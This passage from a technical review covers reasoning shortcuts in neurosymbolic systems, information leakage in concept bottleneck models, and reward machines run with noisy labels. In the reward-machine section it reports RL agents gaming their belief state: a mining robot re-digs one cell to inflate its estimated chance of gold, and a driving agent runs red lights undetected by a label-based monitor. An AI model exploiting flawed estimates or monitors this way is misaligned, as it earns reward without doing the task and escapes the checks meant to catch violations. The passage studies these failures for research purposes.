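DeepStochLog was best at recognising 6s but almost useless on the sums. NeurASP was best on the sums but recognised no 6s. Avoiding one kind of shortcut is therefore poor evidence that a system will avoid the other. MatLP did fairly well on both tests, but it recognised only 42.4% of the 6s in a second collection of handwritten digits.

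### Shortcuts as symmetries of the rules

Renaming the digits in a solved Sudoku grid gives another grid that satisfies all the rules. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use such symmetries to analyse when a set of rules determines what its concepts mean. They treat the possible meanings as solutions to a puzzle whose constraints are the rules. A symmetry is a renaming of the concept values that turns every solution into another solution.

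One test for shortcuts is to swap two values at a time and check whether the rules still hold. If some swap works, there is a shortcut, but a shortcut can exist even if every swap fails. For example, three images show 0, 1 and 2, and a rule requires each digit to be one more than the digit before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but shifting all three by the same amount does not, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are also solutions. Revealing the true digit of one image excludes both.

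In another of their examples, four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3 and the middle two to do the same. Eight arrangements that use each digit once satisfy these rules. Revealing that the second image is a 1 leaves two arrangements, and revealing the first image as well leaves only the intended one. With r possible values and k unintended solutions, ruling out the unintended solutions takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Here r = 4 and k = 7, so log₄ 8 = 1.5 and the minimum is two labels.

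For larger rule sets, a computer has to do the search. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their tests, however, a search for up to 10,000 shortcuts took less than a second even with 21 concepts. On the BDD-OIA driving rules, the search found the full 10,000. Removing the shortcuts from those rules required fixing the meaning of all 21 concepts by hand, so the rules added nothing beyond what the labels supplied. On a simulated driving task with similar rules, 100 repair steps were not enough to remove the shortcuts.

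These driving results are less secure than the digit examples. Takemura and colleagues used a few synthetic samples in place of the full training data, which could exclude further solutions. Xu also points out that their definition of a symmetry applies one renaming to all concepts, and so requires them to share one list of values. It also needs as many values as concepts, whereas the driving task has 20 independent yes-or-no concepts with two values each. (The 21st, "road clear", follows from four of the others.)

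Xu illustrated the problem with a task in which two objects must match in colour, shape and material, and made the three attributes share one numbering. No symmetry then seemed to connect 90.91% of the pairs of solutions. When each attribute could be renamed separately, symmetries connected every pair. The first result also depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the shapes. The meaning of the published shortcut counts, which Xu does not dispute, depends on an encoding that the earlier paper does not specify.

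Symmetries also don't account for the shortcuts that merge concepts. Of the 27 maps for the ordinary driving rule, only 3! = 6 keep all four situations distinct. The other 21 give the same report for at least two situations. Requiring a different report for each situation would exclude those 21, but training a network on stop and go doesn't enforce this.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In the driving example, labelling images with only a red light reduces the 27 maps to nine. Adding labels for images with only a pedestrian reduces them to three, and adding labels for images with both leaves one map. For MNIST-EvenOdd, Takemura and colleagues counted 35 shortcuts and removed them all by fixing two digits.

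Labelling two digits removed the ambiguity in theory, but training still did not reliably find the remaining solution. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training images, but three systems still had concept F1 scores of only 0.01, 0.12 and 0.22. When they also rewarded the networks for spreading their predictions over all the digits, two of the systems reached 0.96 and 0.98, but the third reached only 0.31.

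More varied tasks can separate concepts without any concept labels, as the emergency rule and the fifth digit sum did. Each new rule separates only the concepts it treats differently, so somebody has to find suitable rules and examples. For the emergency rule, this means recording ambulances crossing red lights and also stopping for pedestrians. Even a sufficient set of tasks can fail, as it did with the systems that ignored the fifth sum.

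Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network converts each image into a vector, and a labelled example of each concept provides a reference vector, the prototype. The closer an image's vector f(x) lies to the prototype v_c, the more probable concept c becomes:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − v_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖f(x) − v_k‖²),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives. During training, the network has to get the answers right while keeping images close to the prototypes that they resemble.

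With one labelled image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd from 8% to 97%. An ordinary network reached 64% when it was trained on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies before being taught the sums. However, the method needs an example of nearly every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, omitting the example for one concept lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.65, and omitting the examples for two lowered it to 0.42. The method also assumes that images of the same concept end up near the same prototype, much like the clustering that fixed SATNet.

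On real driving images the gain was much smaller. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts (2,646 yes-or-no labels), and the concept F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The results varied by about 0.15 between runs, and a detector that scores 0.16 is far too poor to support a safety rule. The prototypes did reduce the tendency to merge different concepts, from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is best.

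Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, remove the need to design a new training objective for each task. Their program stores combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules and uses the prototypes to choose among those that fit the answer. If two digits add up to 10, for example, nine pairs are possible, and the program favours the pair that looks most like the labelled examples. Digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd was 96%, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. The tests used only handwritten digits and simple geometric shapes, so they do not show whether the method would do better on photographs of roads.

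Another approach is to have the network process each object separately. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two bits, where the answer is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. A network that reads both bits together can fit the answers with 16 different maps. If the network instead reads each bit separately and in the same way, only two maps remain, the intended map and one that swaps 0 and 1. In the driving example, separation removes every shortcut. If the red-light network can respond only to lights and the pedestrian network only to people, the empty road fixes both "no" reports, and the lone red light and lone pedestrian fix the two "yes" reports.

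For this to work, the two networks must receive different parts of the image. A red-light network that receives the whole frame can still learn to respond to pedestrians, so a detector must first find and crop the traffic light. But that detector is most of what the training was supposed to produce. Simply using more networks does not help much. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave DeepProbLog a separate network for each driving concept and some labelled images, and its concept scores still fell sharply as they added images without concept labels.

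If the data do not determine what a concept means, a system can at least report its uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* describes the goal as assigning equal probability to all combinations of concepts that fit the data equally well.

At a red light, a network trained on the ordinary rule would give a probability of one third each to "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both". Many systems cannot represent this distribution because they predict each concept independently. If each concept has a probability of one half, the chance that neither is present is one quarter, so the rule gives "stop" a probability of only three quarters. Training penalises this, and the probability of "stop" reaches 1 only if the network is certain that the light is red or certain that a pedestrian is present. Training therefore pushes the network towards a certainty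 that the data do not justify.

The 2026 paper on neurosymbolic inference lists three ways to address this problem: an ensemble of networks trained to disagree about the concepts, an extra training term that favours equal probabilities, and a network that predicts the concepts jointly. An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run, and it reveals an ambiguity only if its members resolve it differently. Their disagreements can show people which concepts to label, but do not establish what those concepts mean. Even with ideal uncertainty, the ambulance's network would give a two-thirds chance of a pedestrian at every red light. A cautious controller would then have to stop at all of them, which would make the emergency rule useless.

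## Concept bottleneck models: named predicates that carry extra information

Engineers can label every concept, rather than only a few, to prevent reasoning shortcuts. A concept bottleneck model learns from labels for every concept on a fixed list, then computes its answer from the predicted concepts. Testers can compare each predicted concept with its label, and the accuracy often exceeds 95%. However, the model's score for "red breast" may also reveal the bird's species, and the answer may depend on this extra information. Measuring concept accuracy does not detect this.

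### From image to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their current form in 2020. A neural network called the concept encoder turns an image into one score for each named concept. A label predictor, often a weighted sum, then turns the scores into an answer. In CUB, the most widely used benchmark, the answer is one of 200 bird species, and the 112 concepts describe features such as wing colour and size.

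The design lets people see the concept values behind an answer and correct them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects dots and streaks on a patch of skin and uses them to predict melanoma. A doctor who sees no streaks can set that concept to 0, and the label predictor then computes a new answer. Systems in which a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into an action use the same design.

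Concept bottleneck models can work very well when the list of concepts is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check filled-in Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided and could leave the rest to a person. A concept bottleneck model could decide 79.8% of the boards at that accuracy, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. In a second task, models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. Correcting all the concepts raised the concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

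The label predictor can receive a concept in several forms. A hard concept is 0 or 1. A soft concept is a probability p between 0 and 1, and a logit is the same probability on an unlimited scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). Engineers can train the two parts separately, or train them jointly by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (label error),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training therefore rewards any change to a concept score that helps to predict the label, even if the change has nothing to do with the concept.

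### One concept and four species

Suppose a collection contains four equally common species, and the only concept is "red breast".

| Species | Red breast | Hard concept | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | no | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | yes | 1 | 0.9 |

The true concept narrows the choice to two species, so the best possible label accuracy is 50%. Identifying one of four equally common species takes 2 bits, and the concept supplies 1. The soft scores differ for all four species, so they supply 2 bits and permit 100% label accuracy. With a cut-off at 0.5, every soft score also gives the right value for "red breast", so concept accuracy is 100% in both cases.

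*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of concept leakage. In task leakage, a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does, as in the table. In inter-concept leakage, two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. For example, the score for "red breast" might also indicate whether the beak is hooked. This can help the model predict the right label when it detects beaks poorly.

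With leakage, supplying the true value of a concept can make the model's label wrong. If a person confirms that a bird of species C has a red breast, the score rises from 0.6 to 1. That is closest to the score for species D, so the model changes its correct label from C to D. If people supplied the true concept for every bird, label accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Joint training produces such scores because they can give a lower total error than perfect scores. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure, the soft scores in the table have an average concept error of 0.31 and allow a label error of 0. Perfect scores of 0 and 1 have no concept error but leave a label error of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The soft scores therefore have the lower total whenever λ is below about 2.2.

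Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 also identify all four species, and their concept error is only 0.015. If the label predictor can use such small differences, training favours these scores for any λ up to about 46. Logits make the differences easier to use, since 0.98 and 0.99 become 3.9 and 4.6. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, leakage also fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and raising λ reduced it less with logits. When λ exceeded about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more.

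The example leaks because "red breast" is not enough to identify the species. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from complete lists, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. Such gaps could be dangerous in medicine. The researchers describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list has no concept for this, so the model may encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the model's evidence about the spread.

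Concept scores can leak extra information even when the list of concepts is complete, if the label predictor is too simple. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No cut-off on a weighted sum of the true concept values can give this label. But the encoder can output scores of 0.6 and 0.6 when both concepts are present, 1 and 0.4 when only one is, and 0 and 0 when neither is. The sums are 1.2, 1.4 and 0, so a cut-off at 1.3 gives the right label, and every score is still on the correct side of 0.5. In the experiments by Parisini and colleagues, a label predictor that was too simple for its task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

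### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues first demonstrated these problems in 2021 by mapping which parts of an image influenced each concept score. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that the maps included irrelevant areas such as the background. The concept predictions were accurate, but they relied partly on features that the concepts do not name.

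In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can exploit the extra information in soft concepts. They also found leakage with hard concepts, though later papers disagree on how much. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, describe it as weaker than with soft concepts, while Sinha and Zhang describe it as significantly stronger. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard concepts cannot leak if the encoder is trained separately from the label predictor, and their leakage scores for such models did not differ significantly from zero.

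A hard concept that is always right cannot leak, because it equals the true concept, but a hard concept's mistakes can carry information about the label. Suppose half the birds of each of four equally common species face left. The true concept "faces left" gives no information about the species, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the detector's only mistake is to report "left" for every right-facing bird of species A, the concept is still 87.5% accurate. But the best guess is now A when the detector reports "left" and any other species when it does not, which raises label accuracy to 37.5%. Separate training removes the reward for such mistakes, but a detector can still happen to make more of them on one species than on another. High accuracy therefore limits leakage for hard concepts but not for soft ones.

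### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage as the extra information in a predicted concept, divided by the total uncertainty about the label:

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted concept and y is the label. I is the information that two quantities share, and H is the uncertainty in a single quantity. The score for "red breast" in the example is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

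To test the measure, they compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, trained on images of simple shapes, both models had 100% accuracy on concepts and labels. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. One model still did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

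Because the score measures one concept at a time, it misses information that appears only when several concepts are combined. Makonnen and colleagues instead measure how much information the whole set of predicted concepts adds about the label when the true concepts are already known. In the example, this is 1 bit. They estimate it by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on both the true and predicted concepts. On artificial data, the estimate fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. It also varied with the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for an amount of information.

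A simpler measure is surplus accuracy, the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applied it to images of ten kinds of clothing. The concepts separate these into only six groups (T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, are all "tops"), so a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, and predicted the concepts with 96.7% accuracy. At least 31 points of its accuracy must therefore have come from information that the concepts are not supposed to carry.

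A positive surplus proves leakage, but leakage can also occur when the surplus is zero. For the two models trained on simple shapes, the true concepts already permitted 100% accuracy, so neither model could have a positive surplus, even though one of them depended heavily on leaked information.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage by looking for label information in concepts that should carry little of it. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least correlated concepts, they then compare how well the true and predicted values predict the label. This gives a score from 0 (no leakage) to 1.

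This score has been used to study models whose concept labels come from vision-language models instead of people, which saves a great deal of work. In one task, models predicted gender in photographs of celebrities from 39 other attributes. A model trained on human labels scored 0.41, and four that relied on vision-language models scored 0.42, 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99. All five predicted gender about equally well.

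On bird photographs the order was reversed, with leakage scores of 0.10 for human labels and at most 0.02 for the others. Most of the others recognised the concepts poorly, despite their low leakage. The vision-language models in the study date from 2021 to 2024, and current ones would probably supply better labels. But human labels did not prevent leakage either, as the score of 0.41 shows.

### What happens when people correct the concepts

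The main practical benefit of these models is that people can correct their concept predictions, but leakage can make those corrections reduce accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues used the vision-language model CLIP to label the concepts in the robot task. The resulting concept bottleneck model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but only 53.6% after the researchers replaced all its concept predictions with the true values.

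To find the cause, they rounded each of the model's scores to 0 or 1. Rounding changes none of the model's yes-or-no answers about the concepts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been using the exact size of its scores as well as the concepts they stood for. This test doesn't require knowing the true concepts, so it is useful where human labels are scarce.

Corrections also cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. In one version of the robot task, the list named six foot shapes from the training images instead of the general distinction between pointed and flat feet. Among the test robots, 40% had other foot shapes, so all six concepts were false for them. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

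The person or program making the corrections can also be wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each of which labelled roughly 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

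### Models that bypass their own concepts

A model can also have a low leakage score because it predicts the label without using the concept scores. A design called ECBM computes one internal description of the image and uses it both to detect the concepts and, until somebody corrects a concept, to predict the label. Its concept scores could therefore be free of leakage even if its answer depended entirely on other features of the image. In the robot task with CLIP's labels, correcting at most one concept per robot reduced ECBM's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

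Concept embedding models (CEMs) still make predictions through concepts, but represent each concept by a long vector. The model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the image, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. When Parisini and colleagues gave the concepts more weight in training, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. A tester who examined only the probabilities would see the decrease and miss the increase in the vectors. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged.

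### The case for useful leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and nobody knows in advance which ones a task will need, so a model that uses only the listed concepts must give worse answers. The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. First, the model must retain the information in the image that helps to predict the label and is missing from the concepts. Second, the information about each concept must be in the part of the model that a correction changes, so that correcting the concept leaves the rest intact.

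To encourage this, he adds to the training objective the label error that remains when all the concepts have their true values. He tested the method on bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 22 concept scores and 500 additional numbers with no assigned meaning. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts. Both recognised the concepts about equally well, and correcting their concept scores improved both models' answers.

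Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and restricted models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two differently initialised copies of the restricted model (4.5). Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the restricted one. But the comparison does not show what the 500 unnamed numbers contribute, because many small weights can add up to a large effect. Those numbers are the main difference between a model that is right 73% of the time and one that is right 48% of the time.

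Good responses to corrections are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a network can learn to use concepts that a person supplies without being able to detect them reliably itself. In another of his experiments, an ordinary network became correctable even though its training did not penalise errors in predicting the concepts. It predicted them only moderately well, scoring 81% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

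Parisini and colleagues tested CEMs, whose training includes corrected concepts. On two of five datasets, the vector that an accurate correction selects held more information about the label than the other vector. A correction can therefore improve the answer partly by switching to a vector that leaks more label information.

Espinosa Zarlenga's case is strong for a bird guide or for a doctor who wants a second opinion, because the restricted model is wrong more than half the time. It is weaker for a system with a formal guarantee, because a proof about a rule over the 22 concepts cannot cover an answer that depends on the 500 other numbers. He also accepts that leakage may severely impair corrections when conditions change, and he does not try to refute the concern that models learn misleading coincidences.

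### Removing the extra information or giving it a separate path

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, whose scores are rounded before they reach the label predictor. On the clothing images, two models with hard concepts scored 52.3% and 57.7%, below the 60% that the true concepts permit. Rounding keeps the label predictor from using the extra information but does not remove it from the network, so a monitor or another program that reads the unrounded scores can still receive it.

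Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to remove the extra information itself. They point out that ordinary training requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding anything else, so a sufficiently detailed score could in principle encode the whole image. Their method penalizes any difference between the score and a value that depends only on the true concept. In the example, this would pull the scores for species C and D towards the same number.

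They measured the effect by withholding some features from the concept list and estimating how much the model's internal scores reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares a standard model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Images | Uncertainty removed, standard → penalty | Label accuracy, standard → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
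| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Mammals (AwA2) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On the first two collections, the penalty removed all the measured leakage and most of the label accuracy. Concept accuracy was 100% before and after, so it did not reveal how heavily the standard model had relied on extra information. On photographs of everyday objects, the penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when images vary widely.

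Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can influence which answers. In their clothing model, for example, "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". These restrictions eliminated the model's surplus, which was 30.3 points without them. The restricted model's accuracy was 57.3%.

This blocks leakage through irrelevant concepts, but a relevant concept can still leak. Suppose that in the bird example only species C and D are allowed to depend on "red breast". The label predictor can still distinguish C from D by their scores of 0.6 and 0.9, but it can no longer distinguish A from B. The best label accuracy is therefore 75%, 25 points more than the true concept permits.

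The remaining option is a side channel, a separate path for information that the concepts do not cover. Training then rewards the model less for encoding this information in the concept scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues added a side channel to the clothing model, which raised label accuracy to 92.4% and left concept accuracy at 99.1%. They switched the channel off at random during training so that the model would still use the concepts. They also measured the share of the model's predictive power that came from the concepts, and recommend keeping it above one half. If the share is close to zero, correcting a concept has no effect.

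Operators can switch off the side channel at run time so that the answer depends only on the concepts. This makes it easier to see which answers a rule over the concepts covers. But on the clothing images, a model limited to the concepts cannot exceed 60% accuracy.

### A rule written over a leaky concept

Suppose a car's model distinguishes four kinds of scene: an empty road, a road with parked bicycles, a pedestrian away from any crossing and a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. Its scores for the concept "pedestrian" are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. A rule requires the car to brake whenever the score exceeds 0.5. In tests, concept accuracy is 100% and the car always brakes correctly. As long as the scores stay the same, the leakage does not harm this rule.

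If rain lowers every score by 0.15, the car still brakes for pedestrians on crossings, whose score is now 0.75, but it misses every pedestrian elsewhere, whose score is now 0.45. The same failure can occur in dry weather if an engineer mistakes the score for a probability and raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms. The rule would still contain the word "pedestrian", but it would protect only pedestrians on zebra crossings.

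Concept accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal this, because it depends only on whether each score is above or below 0.5. Tests that separate a concept from its usual surroundings are more informative. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment by Raman and colleagues, who masked the part of an image that contained a concept and found that concept bottleneck models still gave definite values for it. For the car, testers would need images of pedestrians far from any crossing and of crossings with nobody on them, and would have to compare the scores as well as the yes-or-no answers.

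## A mining robot with uncertain labels: errors that repeat over time

Tests of a concept bottleneck model usually score one image at a time, but many rules depend on what happened earlier. A robot that has to take coffee to an office should head for the office only if it already has the coffee. A program that follows such a rule must carry information forward from one label to the next, so one wrong label can cause errors for the rest of the run. Labellers also tend to repeat their mistakes while a robot stays in the same place, and a program that counts each repetition as new evidence can assign a high probability to something false. Li and colleagues show this with a mining robot that digs ten times in one spot and calculates a 97% chance that it has found gold, when the correct figure is 30%.

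### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward machine, a format that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, specifies rewards that depend on the agent's history. It is an automaton, meaning a small set of states with rules for moving between them. If the automaton is in state uₜ, its next state is

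uₜ₊₁ = δ(uₜ, L(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)),

where sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the situations before and after the action aₜ, L is the true labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition rule. A second function assigns a reward to each transition. The automaton serves as the agent's memory. If the agent can observe its situation fully, it can choose the best action from that situation and the automaton's state, without storing its whole history.

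Reward machines can express constraints as well as tasks. An automaton with a state for "has run a red light" can penalise the agent for entering that state and also serve as a runtime monitor for the rule. Engineers can write the automaton by hand or translate it from temporal logic.

When the labels are correct, a standard learning algorithm for small environments converges to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward possible. Li, Chen and colleagues point out in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) that most such methods assume a perfect labelling function. Without one, the agent has to estimate the automaton's state, and its estimate can quickly diverge from the true state.

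### Gold, pyrite and a depot

The mining robot moves around a small grid and has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot in the bottom left corner. The four cells in the rightmost column contain gold, and two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can always identify its position and the depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. For each of the six cells, it has a fixed probability that the cell contains gold. These probabilities are 60% and 30% for the two pyrite cells.

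The automaton starts in the state "no gold" and moves to "has gold" when the robot digs up gold. Reaching the depot ends the run, with a reward of 1 if the automaton is in "has gold" and no reward otherwise. Each move carries a penalty of 0.02, which favours short routes, but there is no penalty for digging.

Li and colleagues compare three ways to track the automaton's state without true labels. The simplest, which they call Naive, treats any probability of at least 50% as "true" and updates the automaton accordingly. When the robot digs in the pyrite cell, which it gives a 60% probability of containing gold, the label is "gold" and the tracked state changes to "has gold". No later label can reverse this, because the automaton has no transition back to "no gold". Suppose this is the only wrong label in a 100-step run, it occurs at step 5, and the robot never finds gold. The tracked state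 is then wrong for the remaining 95 steps, even though 99 of the 100 labels are right.

The second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every automaton state. At each step it considers every state the automaton might have been in and every set of predicates that might now hold, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each new state:

bₜ₊₁(u) = Σ bₜ(u′) × P(σ), summed over all u′ and σ with δ(u′, σ) = u.

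Here bₜ(u′) is the probability of state u′ at step t, and P(σ) is the labeller's probability that exactly the predicates in σ hold. Multiplying the two assumes that each label is independent of what came before.

Suppose the robot keeps digging in the cell that has a 30% probability of gold. Each dig multiplies the probability of "no gold" by 0.7, so after k digs the method gives "has gold" a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

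| Digs in the same cell | Probability of having gold, independent updating | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 30% |

The correct probability stays at 30% because all ten digs are in the same cell, so either all of them produce gold or none do. The 97% figure would be right for ten different cells that each had an independent 30% chance of containing gold.

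When labels tend to be right or wrong together, assuming independence exaggerates the chance that an event has happened at least once. This makes the agent more cautious if the event is a violation, such as running a red light, but the agent may stop too early if the event is a goal. For example, a monitor for "the robot inspected the valve before opening it" could pass a robot that had only looked at the wrong valve many times.

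The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the automaton's state directly from the whole history. In the mining example, Li and colleagues implement it by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell, so ten digs in the same cell leave the belief at 30%. This works because the robot can recognise a cell it has visited before. But no two camera images are exactly alike, and nobody can list which ones will produce the same mistake. For such cases, Li and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, on recorded runs labelled with the true automaton states.

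### How policies exploit a wrong belief

Li and colleagues trained agents with each method in the mining task and three simulated environments. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. Its only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house, but it cannot see which ones remain until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written colour name.

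| Environment | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Predicting the state from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in the 60% pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Often reverses through the red light | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
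| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

In the mining task, the agent estimates the value of an action by averaging over the automaton states, weighted by their probabilities. A higher probability of "has gold" therefore makes the depot look more valuable. The agent can raise this probability legitimately by walking to another cell, but each move incurs a penalty of 0.02. Digging again in the same cell also raises the probability, without this penalty.

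The Traffic Light agent that treats each label as correct goes undetected for a different reason. The light is red less than half the time, so when the agent cannot see it, the most likely label is "not red". The tracked state then records no violation, however often the agent reverses through a red light. A runtime monitor using the same labels would also miss these violations.

Independent updating fails in Kitchen because each chore has a one-third chance of being done from the start, and the method counts this chance again at every step. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it gives each chore a 98% probability of being done, and all three together about 95%. The correct probability for all three is 1 in 27, or about 4%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to enter.

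All these agents received the true rewards during training, so correct rewards alone did not prevent the failures. The risk is greater when the reward comes from the belief, because a false increase in the probability of success earns reward directly.

Agents that predicted the state from the history performed nearly as well as an agent with true labels in all four environments. This method also estimated the automaton's state more accurately than the other two on recorded runs. Agents that relied on a general memory instead of the automaton made little progress in any environment. In Colour Matching, all three tracking methods led to good policies, even though two of them tracked the state poorly on random runs. The labels there are most uncertain when the car is at the edge of the distance that counts as touching a pillar, and a trained agent can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.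 Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that the tracked state is correct.

### Failures that a better labeller would not fix

A perfect labeller would solve the mining robot's problem. Li and colleagues asked whether this is true in general. They call a tracking method consistent if some ideal labeller would make it produce the exact probability of each automaton state, given everything the agent has observed. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe its environment's full state, because the ideal labeller can then return the true labels. When part of the state is hidden, only the method that predicts the automaton's state from the history is consistent.

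A small counterexample shows why. Suppose a predicate A is either true throughout a run or false throughout, with equal probability, and the automaton moves permanently to a new state once A holds. At the first step the agent observes nothing useful, so the correct probability of the new state is 50%. Trusting each label can only give 0% or 100%. Independent updating can give 50%, but if the next observation reveals that A is false, the correct probability falls to 0%. The method cannot go below 50%, because the automaton has no transition out of the new state and the method cannot revise earlier labels in light of later evidence.

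The positive result for the third method is true by definition, because the method returns whatever its model predicts and the proof assumes an ideal model. The proof doesn't show how close a trained network will come to that ideal.

That network also needs a lot of labelled data. Outside the mining task, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 runs per environment and labelled them with the true predicates and automaton states. The runs came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. A new task with a different automaton would need a new network, whereas a predicate labeller can be reused.

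### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the automaton from runs with unreliable labels instead of requiring someone to write it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the method. Both papers use OfficeWorld, a 12 by 9 grid in which an agent has to fetch coffee or mail, or visit four marked places in order, without stepping on decorations.

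Each predicate has a sensor with two known properties: how often it detects the event when the event occurs, and how often it stays silent otherwise. Prob-IRM combines these with how common the event is. In one example, two of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine and the sensor is right 99% of the time in both cases. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%.

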